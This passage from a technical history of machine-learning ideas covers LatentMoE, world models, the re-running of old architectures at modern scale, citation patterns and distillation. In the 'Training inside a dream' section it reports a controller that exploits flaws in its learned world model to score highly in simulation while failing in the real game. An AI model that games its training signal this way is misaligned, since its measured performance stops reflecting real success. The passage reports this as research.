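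NVIDIA's own researchers tested the method in a 73-billion-parameter model that combined Mamba-2 and attention layers and was trained on a trillion tokens. The score on MMLU-Pro rose from 48.3 to 52.9, the average for programming from 52.0 to 55.1, and the average for mathematics from 78.3 to 80.2. The compressed version generated text 12% more slowly for a single request, but the difference was at most 6% with more requests at once. NVIDIA adopted the design in its Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra models, and *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 also uses it.

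Raschka considers the LatentMoE layer in Kimi K3 essentially the same as the one in Nemotron 3 Ultra. According to Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, the layer halves the length of vectors from 7,168 to 3,584 numbers. Its 896 experts with 16 active therefore need about as much memory and computation as 448 full-width experts with 8 active would, apart from the two additional weight tables. The routed experts account for about 49 billion of the 104 billion weights the model uses for each token. The rest are in the attention layers, the shared experts and other parts that process every token.

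Keeping the experts in use is still difficult at this scale, and Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K3*, describes routing as one of the main challenges. Moonshot replaced DeepSeek's gradual bias adjustments with Quantile Balancing, which derives each expert's share of the tokens from the distribution of its scores. For example, an even split would give each expert 16/896, or about 1.8%, of the tokens. Setting each expert's cutoff at the score that 1.8% of tokens exceed would produce this split without a step size to tune.

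## World models

World models predict what will happen next, and an agent can use those predictions to try out plans. They are the only idea in the opening table that Kimi K3 does not use. Several researchers built small neural versions around 1990, but the idea goes back at least to the Second World War.

### Craik's small-scale model

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works by imitating the outside world. A person turns an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, derives new symbols from these, and then acts on the result or compares it with what happens. In this way, an engineer can find out whether a bridge will carry a train before building it.

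Some machines already imitated physical processes. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations of different frequencies much as the tide does. Craik argued that an animal with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could respond to a danger before it arrived. He also warned that every model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. He deliberately left the mechanism open, so nobody could have built a learning machine from his book.

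### Passing an error back through a model

Reversing a truck with a trailer is hard to learn because the driver finds out only at the end how well the manoeuvre went. Nguyen and Widrow solved this problem in simulation with two networks, an emulator and a controller (*Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems*, 1990). The emulator receives four numbers that describe the positions of the truck and trailer, plus a steering signal between −1 (hard right) and +1 (hard left). It learns from random driving to predict the four numbers one small step later. The controller receives the current position and chooses the steering signal.

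Let $J$ be the squared error in the trailer's final angle $z$, $u$ the steering signal and $w$ a weight in the controller. For a single step, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ}{dw} = \frac{dJ}{dz} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial u} \cdot \frac{\partial u}{\partial w}$$

The program can calculate the first factor from the final angle and the last from the controller's weights. The middle factor is how much the angle would change if the steering were slightly different. Backpropagation can calculate this through the emulator, because the emulator is a neural network, but not through a real truck.

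Suppose the trailer ends at 6 degrees instead of 0. Then $J = 36$ and $dJ/dz = 12$. If the emulator's slope is −20 degrees per unit of steering, the product of the first two factors is −240, so steering further left would reduce the error. Training then changes the controller's weights so that it steers further left. In a longer manoeuvre, the error passes back alternately through the emulator and the controller. Each has two layers, so 50 steps amount to a 200-layer network.

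The controller practised about 20,000 times in 16 lessons, the first of which started half a truck length from the dock. By the end, its typical sideways error was 3% of a truck length and its typical angle error was about 7 degrees. The task needed fewer hidden units than the controller's 25. *A simplified neural network solution through problem decomposition* describes a controller with only two, built by hand from simpler subtasks, that worked just as well.

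Jordan and Rumelhart (1991), in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, applied the same principle to any case where an unknown system lies between actions and their results. For example, a teacher can show a robot where its hand should be without knowing the right joint angles. Jordan called a network that predicts an action's result a "forward model". With Robert Jacobs, he noted in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling* that such a model can often be trained separately, because it depends only on the system under control.

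This method tolerates a fairly inaccurate model. Nguyen and Widrow calculated the final parking error from the truck's true equations of motion and used the emulator only for the slopes. A slope with the right sign still moves the controller in a useful direction, even if its size is wrong.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, Schmidhuber used two recurrent networks, a controller and a model, so that the system could also handle tasks in which the current input leaves out relevant information. The model predicted all of the controller's next inputs, including special "pain" signals, and backpropagation through the model trained the controller to reduce the pain. Hochreiter and a fellow student, Klaus Bergner, tested the method on balancing a pole on a moving cart without measurements of speed. Before training, the pole fell after about 25 steps. Within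 a few hundred trials, it sometimes stayed up for more than 1,000, but the best results came from replacing the learned model with hand-written equations.

Schmidhuber also described two problems that can arise when both networks learn at once. The model can forget situations that the controller no longer visits, and the controller can settle on one action, so the model never learns what other actions would do. To address this, he proposed artificial curiosity, an additional reward whenever the model's prediction is wrong. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, explains that this reward is flawed because an agent could sit forever in front of a television showing random noise. His 1991 version avoids this by rewarding improvement in the model's predictions, since predictions of random noise cannot improve.

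### The Dyna loop

In Dyna, which Richard Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, summarised in 1990, the model supplies additional practice instead of slopes. The system stores a value $e(x)$ for each state $x$, an estimate of the future reward from there, and repeats these steps:

1. Decide whether the next step will be real or imagined.
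2. Start from the current state if the step is real, or pick any state if it is imagined.
3. Choose an action.
4. Get the next state $y$ and the reward $r$ from the world or from the model.
5. If the step was real, update the model.
6. Move $e(x)$ towards $r + \gamma e(y)$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.
7. Make the action more likely if $r + \gamma e(y)$ was higher than $e(x)$, and less likely if it was lower.

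Suppose a corridor leads from A through B and C to a goal worth 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. All values start at zero, and each update replaces the old value completely. After one trip, only C's value has changed, to 1. By trial and error alone, the agent would need a second trip to raise B's value to 0.9 and a third to raise A's to 0.81. With Dyna, the agent can simulate the move from B to C and then the move from A to B, and so update both values before taking another real step.

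Sutton tested this on a maze of 6 by 9 squares. With 100 imagined steps for each real one, the system usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, it had already learned good moves for much of the maze, while a system without imagined steps had learned only the final move.

He also changed the maze after the systems had learned it. When he blocked the short path, the basic version earned almost no further reward, while two versions built on a different learning rule, Q-learning, found the way round. When he opened a shortcut, only one version found it. That version gave a bonus for trying an action again. The bonus grew with the square root of the time since the last attempt, and it caused some wasted moves when the maze stayed the same.

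Sutton's model was a table with one entry for each combination of square and action, at most 216 entries. A table wouldn't work for camera images, because the same image almost never occurs twice.

### Compounding errors and exploited mistakes

A model that imagines many steps in a row has to start each prediction from its previous one. If each step adds an error $\varepsilon$ and the system multiplies any existing deviation by $a$, the total after $n$ steps is

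$$\varepsilon\,(1 + a + a^2 + \cdots + a^{n-1})$$

With an error of 0.1 degrees per step, the predicted angle is off by these amounts:

| Steps imagined | Deviations shrink by 10% per step | Deviations persist | Deviations grow by 10% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1° | 0.1° | 0.1° |
| 10 | 0.7° | 1.0° | 1.6° |
| 20 | 0.9° | 2.0° | 5.7° |
| 50 | 1.0° | 5.0° | 116° |

A reversing trailer belongs in the last column, since a small bend between truck and trailer tends to grow until the two jackknife. One-step accuracy that is ample for one system can therefore be useless for another. *Organizing Experience* points out that when a model is wrong, long imagined runs can end in states that don't correspond to any real one. Dyna mostly avoids this by imagining one step at a time, but each step then reveals little about distant consequences.

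The other difficulty is that a controller searches for plans the model scores highly, including plans that score highly only because the model overestimates them. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth exactly 0, and the model's estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 3.2. A better search makes this worse because it finds larger overestimates.

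### Training inside a dream

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller for a video game entirely inside a learned model. The player had to dodge fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps, and the score was the number of steps survived. The system had three parts, two of them trained on 10,000 recorded games of random play:

- V compressed each video frame to 64 numbers.
- M, an LSTM, predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die.
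- C, the controller, was a single layer with 1,088 weights.

The vision model (V) helped make the approach feasible by letting the predictive model (M) predict a short vector instead of an image. Training the controller (C) also worked differently from 1990. An evolutionary method tried many slightly different controllers and favoured those that survived longest in M's simulation of the game, so no error had to pass back through M.

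C soon learned to exploit flaws in M. The companion paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), describes how easily a controller finds behaviour that does well in the model but fails in the real environment, usually by reaching states unlike the training data. M predicts a probability distribution over possible next frames, and a temperature setting $\tau$ controls how widely the program samples from it. At $\tau = 0.1$, M nearly always produced its most likely prediction, and the monsters never fired. The remedy was to raise the temperature, which made the dream less predictable, so C could not depend on one particular flaw.

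| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored about 210 in the real game, slightly more than the controllers with near-perfect dream scores. The best controller was trained in a dream harder than the real game. But Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing controllers in the real game, so this method limits cheating but still requires real tests.

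Since then, researchers have used "world model" for at least three things: a compressed simulation for planning, a generator of interactive video, and the knowledge of the world that a language model acquires from text.

### Compressed simulations for planning

DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learns to play games without being told the rules. One network turns the current position into a hidden state $s_0$. A second predicts the reward and next hidden state for each action, and a third estimates the best moves and the likely final outcome:

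$$r_k, s_k = g(s_{k-1}, a_k), \qquad p_k, v_k = f(s_k)$$

A search program uses these predictions to explore hundreds of possible continuations before each move. The hidden state needs only enough information to predict rewards, good moves and outcomes, not enough to redraw the board. During training, the model runs for five steps on its own predictions, which teaches it to stay accurate over short sequences.

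At chess and shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules built in, and at Go it slightly surpassed it. It also set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games. On Atari, however, searching further stopped helping at around 100 simulated moves, and MuZero's developers suspected that errors in the learned model caused this.

Danijar Hafner's Dreamer systems follow *World Models* more closely. Their model combines a recurrent state $h_t$ with a random part $z_t$, an arrangement that *DreamTest* (2026) explains in detail:

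$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

During training, one network infers $z_t$ from $h_t$ and the new observation, while another learns to predict $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone. Imagined runs have no new observations, so the system uses only the second network. Dreamer learns from many imagined runs of about 15 steps and, like Dyna, uses a learned value to estimate the reward after that. In the last column of the error table, the error after 15 steps would be about 3 degrees instead of 116.

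*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2025, presents the third version, DreamerV3. It was the first program to learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a sequence of easier lessons. Minecraft generates a new world for each game, and experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. In a version where blocks broke faster than usual, every DreamerV3 agent found one within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play. Switching off parts of the training signal showed that Dreamer learns mainly from predicting its observations and much less from rewards. MuZero's design depends on the opposite assumption, that a model needs to represent only what matters for the task.

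Dreamer 4, which has a 2-billion-parameter model, learned Minecraft from recorded human play without playing the game itself during training. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, and it did much better than OpenAI's earlier VPT agent while using a hundredth of the data. It also beat agents that only imitated the recorded players, which is good evidence that practice inside the world model helps beyond imitation. But it was unreliable, making an iron pickaxe in 29% of its hour-long test games and finding a diamond in 0.7%.

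These results support using compressed simulations to learn from less real experience. That would be valuable for robots, which can't safely learn through millions of falls. *DreamTest* applies Dreamer's design to finding situations in which a trained agent will fail, another problem where mistakes have serious consequences. However, nearly all the strong results come from games and simulators with a clear reward, and planning over much longer periods remains unsolved. The results also don't show that a system that already reasons well in language would need a compressed simulation.

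### Interactive video

A second group of models generates what a player would see. Google DeepMind trained its first Genie model (2024) on 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional games, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. Part of the model had to summarise the change between successive frames as one of eight codes, and these codes worked as controls for actions such as moving left and jumping. Genie 3 (August 2025) produces a three-dimensional scene from a text description. A person can move around in the scene at 24 frames per second, and it stays consistent for a few minutes.

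Such a model could provide an almost unlimited variety of practice environments. DeepMind has already placed its game-playing agent SIMA in scenes generated by Genie 3, and Waymo has adapted Genie 3 to simulate rare situations on the road. But as with earlier flawed simulations, a controller trained in generated video can exploit errors in the video, and realistic images make those errors harder for people to notice.

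Generated video can also look right without following physical laws. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance trained video models on simple simulations of balls moving and colliding. The models were accurate for speeds and sizes like those in training. Outside that range they tended to copy the nearest training example instead of applying the law of motion, and making the models larger did not fix this.

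Memory is another weakness. An agent that returns to a room should find it as it was, but the model can rely only on frames it generated earlier. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) compared four designs over sessions of 512 steps in unfamiliar worlds. When the stored history contained true frames, a compacted record of it helped all four. When the models had to store their own predictions for revisited rooms, the two designs whose lower layers look back only a limited distance lost almost all ability to retrieve earlier context. Memory tests that use true frames can therefore be misleading about how a model will perform in a world it generates itself.

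As a part of AGI, interactive video has weaker support than compressed simulation. It is useful for training and testing agents, but an agent deciding whether to open a door doesn't need to predict the grain of the wood. (This is also Yann LeCun's objection to predicting pixels.)

### What language models know implicitly

A language model has no separate simulator, but predicting text can require knowledge of the situation it describes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it the board. They could still read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26% for an untrained network. When they changed the activations to alter a piece on this internal board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, which showed that it was using that board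 to make its predictions.

An internal model of this kind can also be badly wrong even when its predictions look excellent. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models nearly always gave valid turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained impossible roads and flyovers. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Planning depends on this ability to handle change, because a plan is often something nobody has tried before.

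In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which an observer could recover from its choices. The better the agent performs and the longer its goals take, the more accurate this model has to be. An agent that pursues only immediate rewards doesn't need such a model. The proof assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely, which isn't true in the real world. If the result also holds there, AGI will need a world model in Craik's sense, but that model could be spread through the weights of an ordinary language model instead of being a separate part like Schmidhuber's.

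## Old designs run again with modern data and compute

Most of the old ideas returned while computers, datasets and training methods were all improving, so their histories can't show how much each improvement contributed. A more direct test is to rebuild an old design, train it with today's data and hardware, and see how much of the gap to current systems closes. If most of it closes, the original paper already contained the essentials; otherwise, the later changes were necessary. One such test scaled up the 2003 language model, which did better than expected.

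### LeCun's digit reader after 33 years

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten zip codes. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights at many positions in an image. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 pictures of single digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 5.0% of the test images.

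Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt it in 2022. The original images had apparently been lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection, to the same size. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out. His version trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 82 of 2,007 test images, or 4.1%. He then added newer methods one after another, keeping the number of training images the same:

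| Methods added so far | Passes through the data | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (the 1989 recipe) | 23 | 82 |
| Softmax output with a matching error function | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a newer form of gradient descent | 23 | 72 |
| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and a simpler activation function | 80 | 32 |

Later ideas alone therefore removed about 60% of the errors. The two most useful steps, the shifts and dropout (which switches off random activations during training), make it harder for a network to memorise its training images. The softmax output had eliminated every error on the training images without improving the test result.

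More data also helped. With 50,000 training images, the 1989 recipe made 54 errors instead of 82, and adding the newer methods reduced that to 24. Karpathy gives one result per setting, so differences of a few errors could be chance. Even with the images, LeCun's group could not easily have done the same, because Karpathy's 100 passes through the larger dataset, about 30 times as much training as in 1989, would have taken the Sun workstation three months.

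The basic design held up well. When Karpathy replaced it with a tiny transformer for images that had about as many weights, the results were worse. He expected further progress to require a larger network, and so a faster computer. He also thought several later inventions, such as residual connections, only become relevant in much larger models.

### The original LSTM at larger scale

Reading digits is very different from modeling language. For text, the natural old design to scale up is the LSTM, which was the leading choice before the transformer.

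For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study best known for its work on transformers, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) also trained LSTMs on web pages. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of the context as well as transformers did, but they fell behind on later ones. The transformer's advantage thus depended on having a long text to look back over, so it could not have shown up in Elman's sentences of two or three words.

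In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured how much computation the switch to transformers saves. If an old method needs $C$ operations to reach some level of error and a new one needs only $C/f$, the compute-equivalent gain is $f$. Gundlach and colleagues let $f$ vary with $C$, whereas earlier estimates mostly treated it as fixed for each invention.

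Researchers trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million weights and transformers with up to 29 million on the same web text. The LSTM was a generic design that would have been available in 2012, but they modernised its training. For example, they removed dropout, a usual part of LSTM training that is useful when text is scarce. With plentiful web text, removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

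For each design, they fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of computation:

$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. A larger $\alpha$ means the rest of the loss falls faster as computation grows.

| Design | $A$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with early components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
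| Transformer with current components | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM improves more slowly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the current transformer to get within 3.4 of the minimum loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Old designs given modern data can therefore fall further behind as they grow.

### Why a small experiment can miss a large gain

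The fitted curves give the following losses above the minimum for an LSTM and a current transformer:

$$C = 10^{13}: \quad 39.7 \times 10^{-0.871} \approx 5.34 \quad \text{and} \quad 86.2 \times 10^{-1.209} \approx 5.33$$

$$C = 10^{22}: \quad 39.7 \times 10^{-1.474} \approx 1.33 \quad \text{and} \quad 86.2 \times 10^{-2.046} \approx 0.78$$

The LSTM and the attention-based design are equally good at $10^{13}$ operations, and the formula favours the LSTM below that. By a rough count, training the 1989 digit reader took $6 \times 10^{10}$ operations. At the speed of that training run, LeCun's workstation would have needed over a year to reach $10^{13}$. A researcher of the time who compared the two designs on ordinary text could reasonably have concluded that attention was worthless.

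These curves are fitted to experiments with at least $10^{16}$ operations, so the first line illustrates the principle and doesn't reconstruct a 1990s result. A well-chosen toy task can also reveal an advantage that doesn't show up in average loss, as the LSTM's tests with long gaps did in 1997. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that the problem still exists, because some methods might do worse than current ones in small experiments but better in large ones, which researchers would have little reason to pay for.

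They also used their curves to break down the progress of a whole decade. An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of about 3,360 at the scale of 2023:

- The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A better division of computation between model size and training text contributed 3.7. The rule that Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020 would spend a tenfold budget on a model 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2.
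- Everything else they included, such as mixture of experts and newer components, contributed 2.6.

These factors multiply, so a fair way to compare them is by their logarithms. By that measure, the switch to transformers accounts for $\log 352 / \log 3360 \approx 72\%$ of the progress these factors explain. The switch and the better division of computation together account for 88%.

Smaller improvements also added up to less than expected. Tests that reversed four changes made to transformers since 2017, one at a time, implied a combined gain of 3.55, but reversing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Experiments that remove one modern part can therefore exaggerate its contribution.

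The figure of 352 is much less certain than the measured gap of 8 to 29 times because it extends the curves to more than 10,000 times as much computation as the experiments used. If the difference between the two values of $\alpha$ were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning might make LSTMs scale better. But their training texts were only 128 tokens long, so the LSTMs rarely faced the long contexts in which they had done badly in 2020. The comparison also counts only arithmetic, so it leaves out the LSTM's other handicap, its slow step-by-step training.

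### LSTMs that train in parallel

Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, asked how much of the LSTM one has to remove to get rid of that handicap. In the forget gate, the obstacle is the term with the previous output $y_{t-1}$:

$$f_t = \sigma(W x_t + U y_{t-1})$$

They deleted this term, along with the corresponding terms in the input gate and the new content, so that a parallel scan could compute the memory. They also dropped the output gate and the squashing functions, and for some tasks rescaled the two remaining gates to sum to 1.

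On an older graphics processor, the new version ran a training step 235 times faster than a normal LSTM at 512 tokens and 1,361 times faster at 4,096 tokens. Both programs used plain PyTorch code. Standard LSTM software is much better optimised, so the practical difference would be smaller. The new version also needed about 88% more memory during training.

However, without the deleted term, a layer's choice of what to store no longer depends on what it has already read. In a test that required copying certain tokens and ignoring the filler between them, one simplified layer got 37.6% right, two layers got 85.7%, and three got 96.0%. Extra layers can make up for some of this loss because the gates in the upper layers receive the outputs of the layers below, which do depend on earlier tokens.

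The simplified LSTM had a loss of 1.555 on the works of Shakespeare, read one character at a time, compared with 1.547 for a transformer and 1.575 for Mamba. This test is too small to answer the question in the title. The transformer began to overfit, and the comparison doesn't show how the designs would differ with billions of words. Feng and colleagues had only processors with 16 gigabytes of memory, but they expect the results to hold at larger scales because their layers are similar to newer recurrent models.

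Sepp Hochreiter's group in Linz had already tried a more ambitious redesign. *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024) identified three weaknesses in the LSTM: it has trouble replacing a stored item when a better one comes along, each cell holds only one number, and training can't run in parallel.

Their answer to the first weakness is an exponential gate. Suppose a cell has stored the value 10 with a gate value of 1 and then reads a more important item with the value 20. The old input gate can't exceed 1, so the new item can outweigh the old one only if the forget gate closes at the right moment. An exponential gate can open to $e^3 \approx 20$. The cell also keeps track of the total gate weight and divides by it, so it now returns

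$$\frac{1 \times 10 + 20 \times 20}{1 + 20} \approx 19.5$$

To address the second weakness, they replaced the single number with the fast-weight matrix of 1991 and added gates. To address the third, they removed the connections from previous outputs to the gates, as Feng and colleagues did a few months later. They kept these connections in a second type of cell because they help a network track a changing situation.

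Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, then compared xLSTM with transformers in 672 training runs. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion weights and trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of computation they tested, a range of almost five orders of magnitude. Its memory takes less arithmetic than attention, so the same amount of computation can train a larger model. The best models of both kinds had similar losses at similar sizes, which suggests that this saving explains most of xLSTM's lead.

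The saving also grows with context length. At longer contexts, attention used more of the transformer's compute budget and the best transformer for a given budget got smaller, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size.

The result warrants caution, partly because Hochreiter and several of his co-authors work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. They compared it with a transformer modelled on Llama 2, which lacks the mixture-of-experts layers and less compute-intensive attention of current models, and they measured average loss rather than exact recall. Still, they tested a much wider range of scales than the experiments with the original LSTM did, and found the opposite result.

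All the xLSTM models in that comparison used only the matrix cells. The LSTM that competes with transformers therefore lacks the 1997 version's feedback into the gates, and its memory design comes from a different paper. The result depended on these changes as well as on computing power, although the additive memory and the gates are still recognisable.

### The vowel experiment again

Re-running an old experiment can also show whether the original advantage was real. In cybertronai's version of the 1991 vowel test, the experts again divided the work. The gate used only two of the four, one for the front vowels and one for the back vowels. Over five runs, the mixture averaged 92.8% on unfamiliar speakers, compared with 90.1% for an ordinary network with the same number of weights. But the mixture, which had learned faster than the ordinary network in 1991, now needed about 22 passes through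 the data to reach 90%, while the ordinary network needed about 12.

cybertronai attributes the lost speed-up mainly to simpler input, on the assumption that the 1991 system received about 100 numbers describing the full sound spectrum. That can't be the reason, because Jacobs, Jordan and their colleagues also used only two formants. The training method seems a more likely cause. The ordinary network took over 2,000 passes in 1991, though with a different stopping rule. The new version adjusts its weights after every 32 recordings and uses an error function designed for classification. If these changes help an ordinary network more than a mixture, the original speed-up may have depended on how slowly ordinary networks trained at the time. Nobody appears to have tested this.

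### What each idea needed besides compute

Researchers have re-run only a few of the original designs at scale, so most of the table below compares the first version of an idea with the version that worked. This comparison doesn't prove that every change was necessary. A dash means there was no major change of that kind, although nearly all the ideas benefited from more data.

The digit-reading network needed the least change. Among the components of language models, the LSTM returned almost unchanged in the 2010s, with little more than the forget gate added. The versions that matter now changed more. Almost all the designs needed better formulas, and parallel algorithms mattered most for the recurrent ones.

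| Idea | Changed formula | Parallel algorithm | Data | New purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional digit reader | Protection against overfitting | – | More images | – |
| Learned word vectors | Softmax output, later scoring only a few random words | – | Billions of words of text | From family relationships to general text |
| Gates | Forget gate, later gates that ignore the previous output | Scan or block method for the simplified versions | – | – |
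| Residual connections | Gates removed, batch normalisation added | – | Over a million labelled photographs | From carrying signals through time to carrying them through layers |
| Attention | Learned queries and keys | Recurrent network removed | Translated sentences, later web text | From estimating curves to finding relevant tokens |
| Fast weights | Forget gates and error correction | Block method | – | – |
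| Delta rule | Rescaled keys and a learned write strength | Block method | – | From training a network to updating its short-term memory |
| Linear recurrence | HiPPO's matrix, later coefficients that depend on the input | Scan, later block method | – | From estimating signals to modelling text |
| Mixture of experts | Only the highest-scoring experts run, with balanced use | Experts spread over many chips | – | From faster learning to larger models |
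| World models | Compressed observations and predictions with a random part | – | Recorded play and video | – |

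## Reused or reinvented: how old ideas came back

The ideas in that table were all published long before they were widely used, but later researchers didn't necessarily get them from the original publications. A quick way to investigate is to check whom the later papers credit.

### What the revival papers cite

Mixture of experts is the clearest case of reuse. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues trace the approach to the 1991 experts paper and the 1994 tree of experts. They say they build on the 2013 network by David Eigen and colleagues, who had already raised the possibility of running only some of the experts. Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote both the 1991 and 2017 papers.

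*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), the ResNet paper, only partly credits earlier work. It cites the LSTM for its gates but not for its additive path, and it describes highway networks, which had appeared seven months earlier, as "concurrent" work. For vanishing gradients it cites the 1994 paper by Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, not Hochreiter's thesis. It also names other precursors, including a direct connection from a network's input to its output that 1990s textbooks describe.

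Katharopoulos and colleagues cite no work on fast weights in their 2020 paper on linear attention. They say their inspiration came from faster ways of computing a softmax over many categories. They appear to have reinvented the 1991 fast-weight update, and Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber pointed out the match a year later.

| Later work | Older idea | Credit given | Shared author |
|---|---|---|---|
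| Neural language model, 2003 | Learned word vectors, 1986 and 1990 | Yes, as the source | None |
| Translation with attention, 2014 | Kernel regression and the memories of the 1980s | None | None |
| ResNet, 2015 | LSTM, 1997 | Only for its gates | None |
| ResNet, 2015 | Highway networks, 2015 | As concurrent work | None |
| Sparse expert layers, 2017 | Mixture of experts, 1991 | Yes, as the origin | Hinton |
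| Linear transformer, 2020 | Fast weights, 1991 | None | None |
| Linear transformer with the delta rule, 2021 | Fast weights, 1991 | Yes | Schmidhuber |

Citations are imperfect evidence because researchers sometimes add one as a courtesy after finishing the work, and they can also absorb an idea from colleagues without seeing the original paper. Even so, the last column suggests that ideas came back through people who already knew them at least as often as through people reading old papers. Hinton also returned to fast weights in 2016, almost thirty years after his first paper on them, and Schmidhuber co-wrote both *Highway Networks* and *World Models*. The 2003 language model is the best example here of researchers building on old papers that none of them had written.

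### Distillation

In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network that has already been trained. Schmidhuber described a version of this in April 1991, while looking for a way around vanishing gradients.

Schmidhuber's neural sequence chunker was a stack of recurrent networks. The lowest network tried to predict each next input and passed on only the inputs it failed to predict, so the network above it read a much shorter sequence. Suppose the lowest network fails to predict 20 of 1,000 inputs, and each step multiplies the training signal by 0.9. Over the whole sequence, the signal falls to about 0.12 of its original strength in the upper network, compared with about $10^{-46}$ in the lower one. According to Schmidhuber, the method had solved tasks more than 1,000 steps deep by 1993.

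Schmidhuber also wanted to merge the stack into a single network. He trained the lower network (the automatiser) to imitate the upper one (the chunker), while retraining it on its earlier skills so that it wouldn't forget them.

An ensemble, which averages the predictions of many models, is often more accurate than any one of them but takes a lot of computation to run. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained one small model to imitate an ensemble by reproducing its answers.

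Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, credit Caruana's group with pioneering this strategy, and their introduction doesn't mention the chunker. They wanted the student to learn from the teacher's very small probabilities. A teacher might rate a particular handwritten 2 as a thousand times more likely to be a 3 (probability $10^{-6}$) than a 7 (probability $10^{-9}$). This reveals which digit the 2 resembles more, but numbers this small have almost no effect on training. The solution was to divide the scores by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax. If $v_i$ are the teacher's scores and $z_i$ the student's, then

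$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and the student minimises $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$. With $T = 20$, and counting only these three digits, the teacher's probabilities become 0.54 for the 2, 0.27 for the 3 and 0.19 for the 7.

Hinton and colleagues report that Caruana's group had avoided the problem by matching the scores directly. They then show that this is a special case of their own method. The derivative of the new objective with respect to $z_i$ is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. If $T$ is large and each network's scores average zero, this is approximately

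$$\frac{z_i - v_i}{N T^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of categories. Apart from the constant factor, it is the derivative of $\tfrac{1}{2}(z_i - v_i)^2$.

| | Chunker and automatiser, 1991 | Caruana's group | Hinton and colleagues, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Upper network in a stack | Ensemble | Ensemble or one large network |
| What the student imitates | The teacher's behaviour | The teacher's scores | The teacher's softened probabilities |
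| Purpose | Merging networks that work at different speeds | Cheaper use | Cheaper use |

On handwritten digits, the large teacher made 67 test errors and a small network trained normally made 146. The same small network made 74 when trained on the teacher's softened probabilities. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one weight, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

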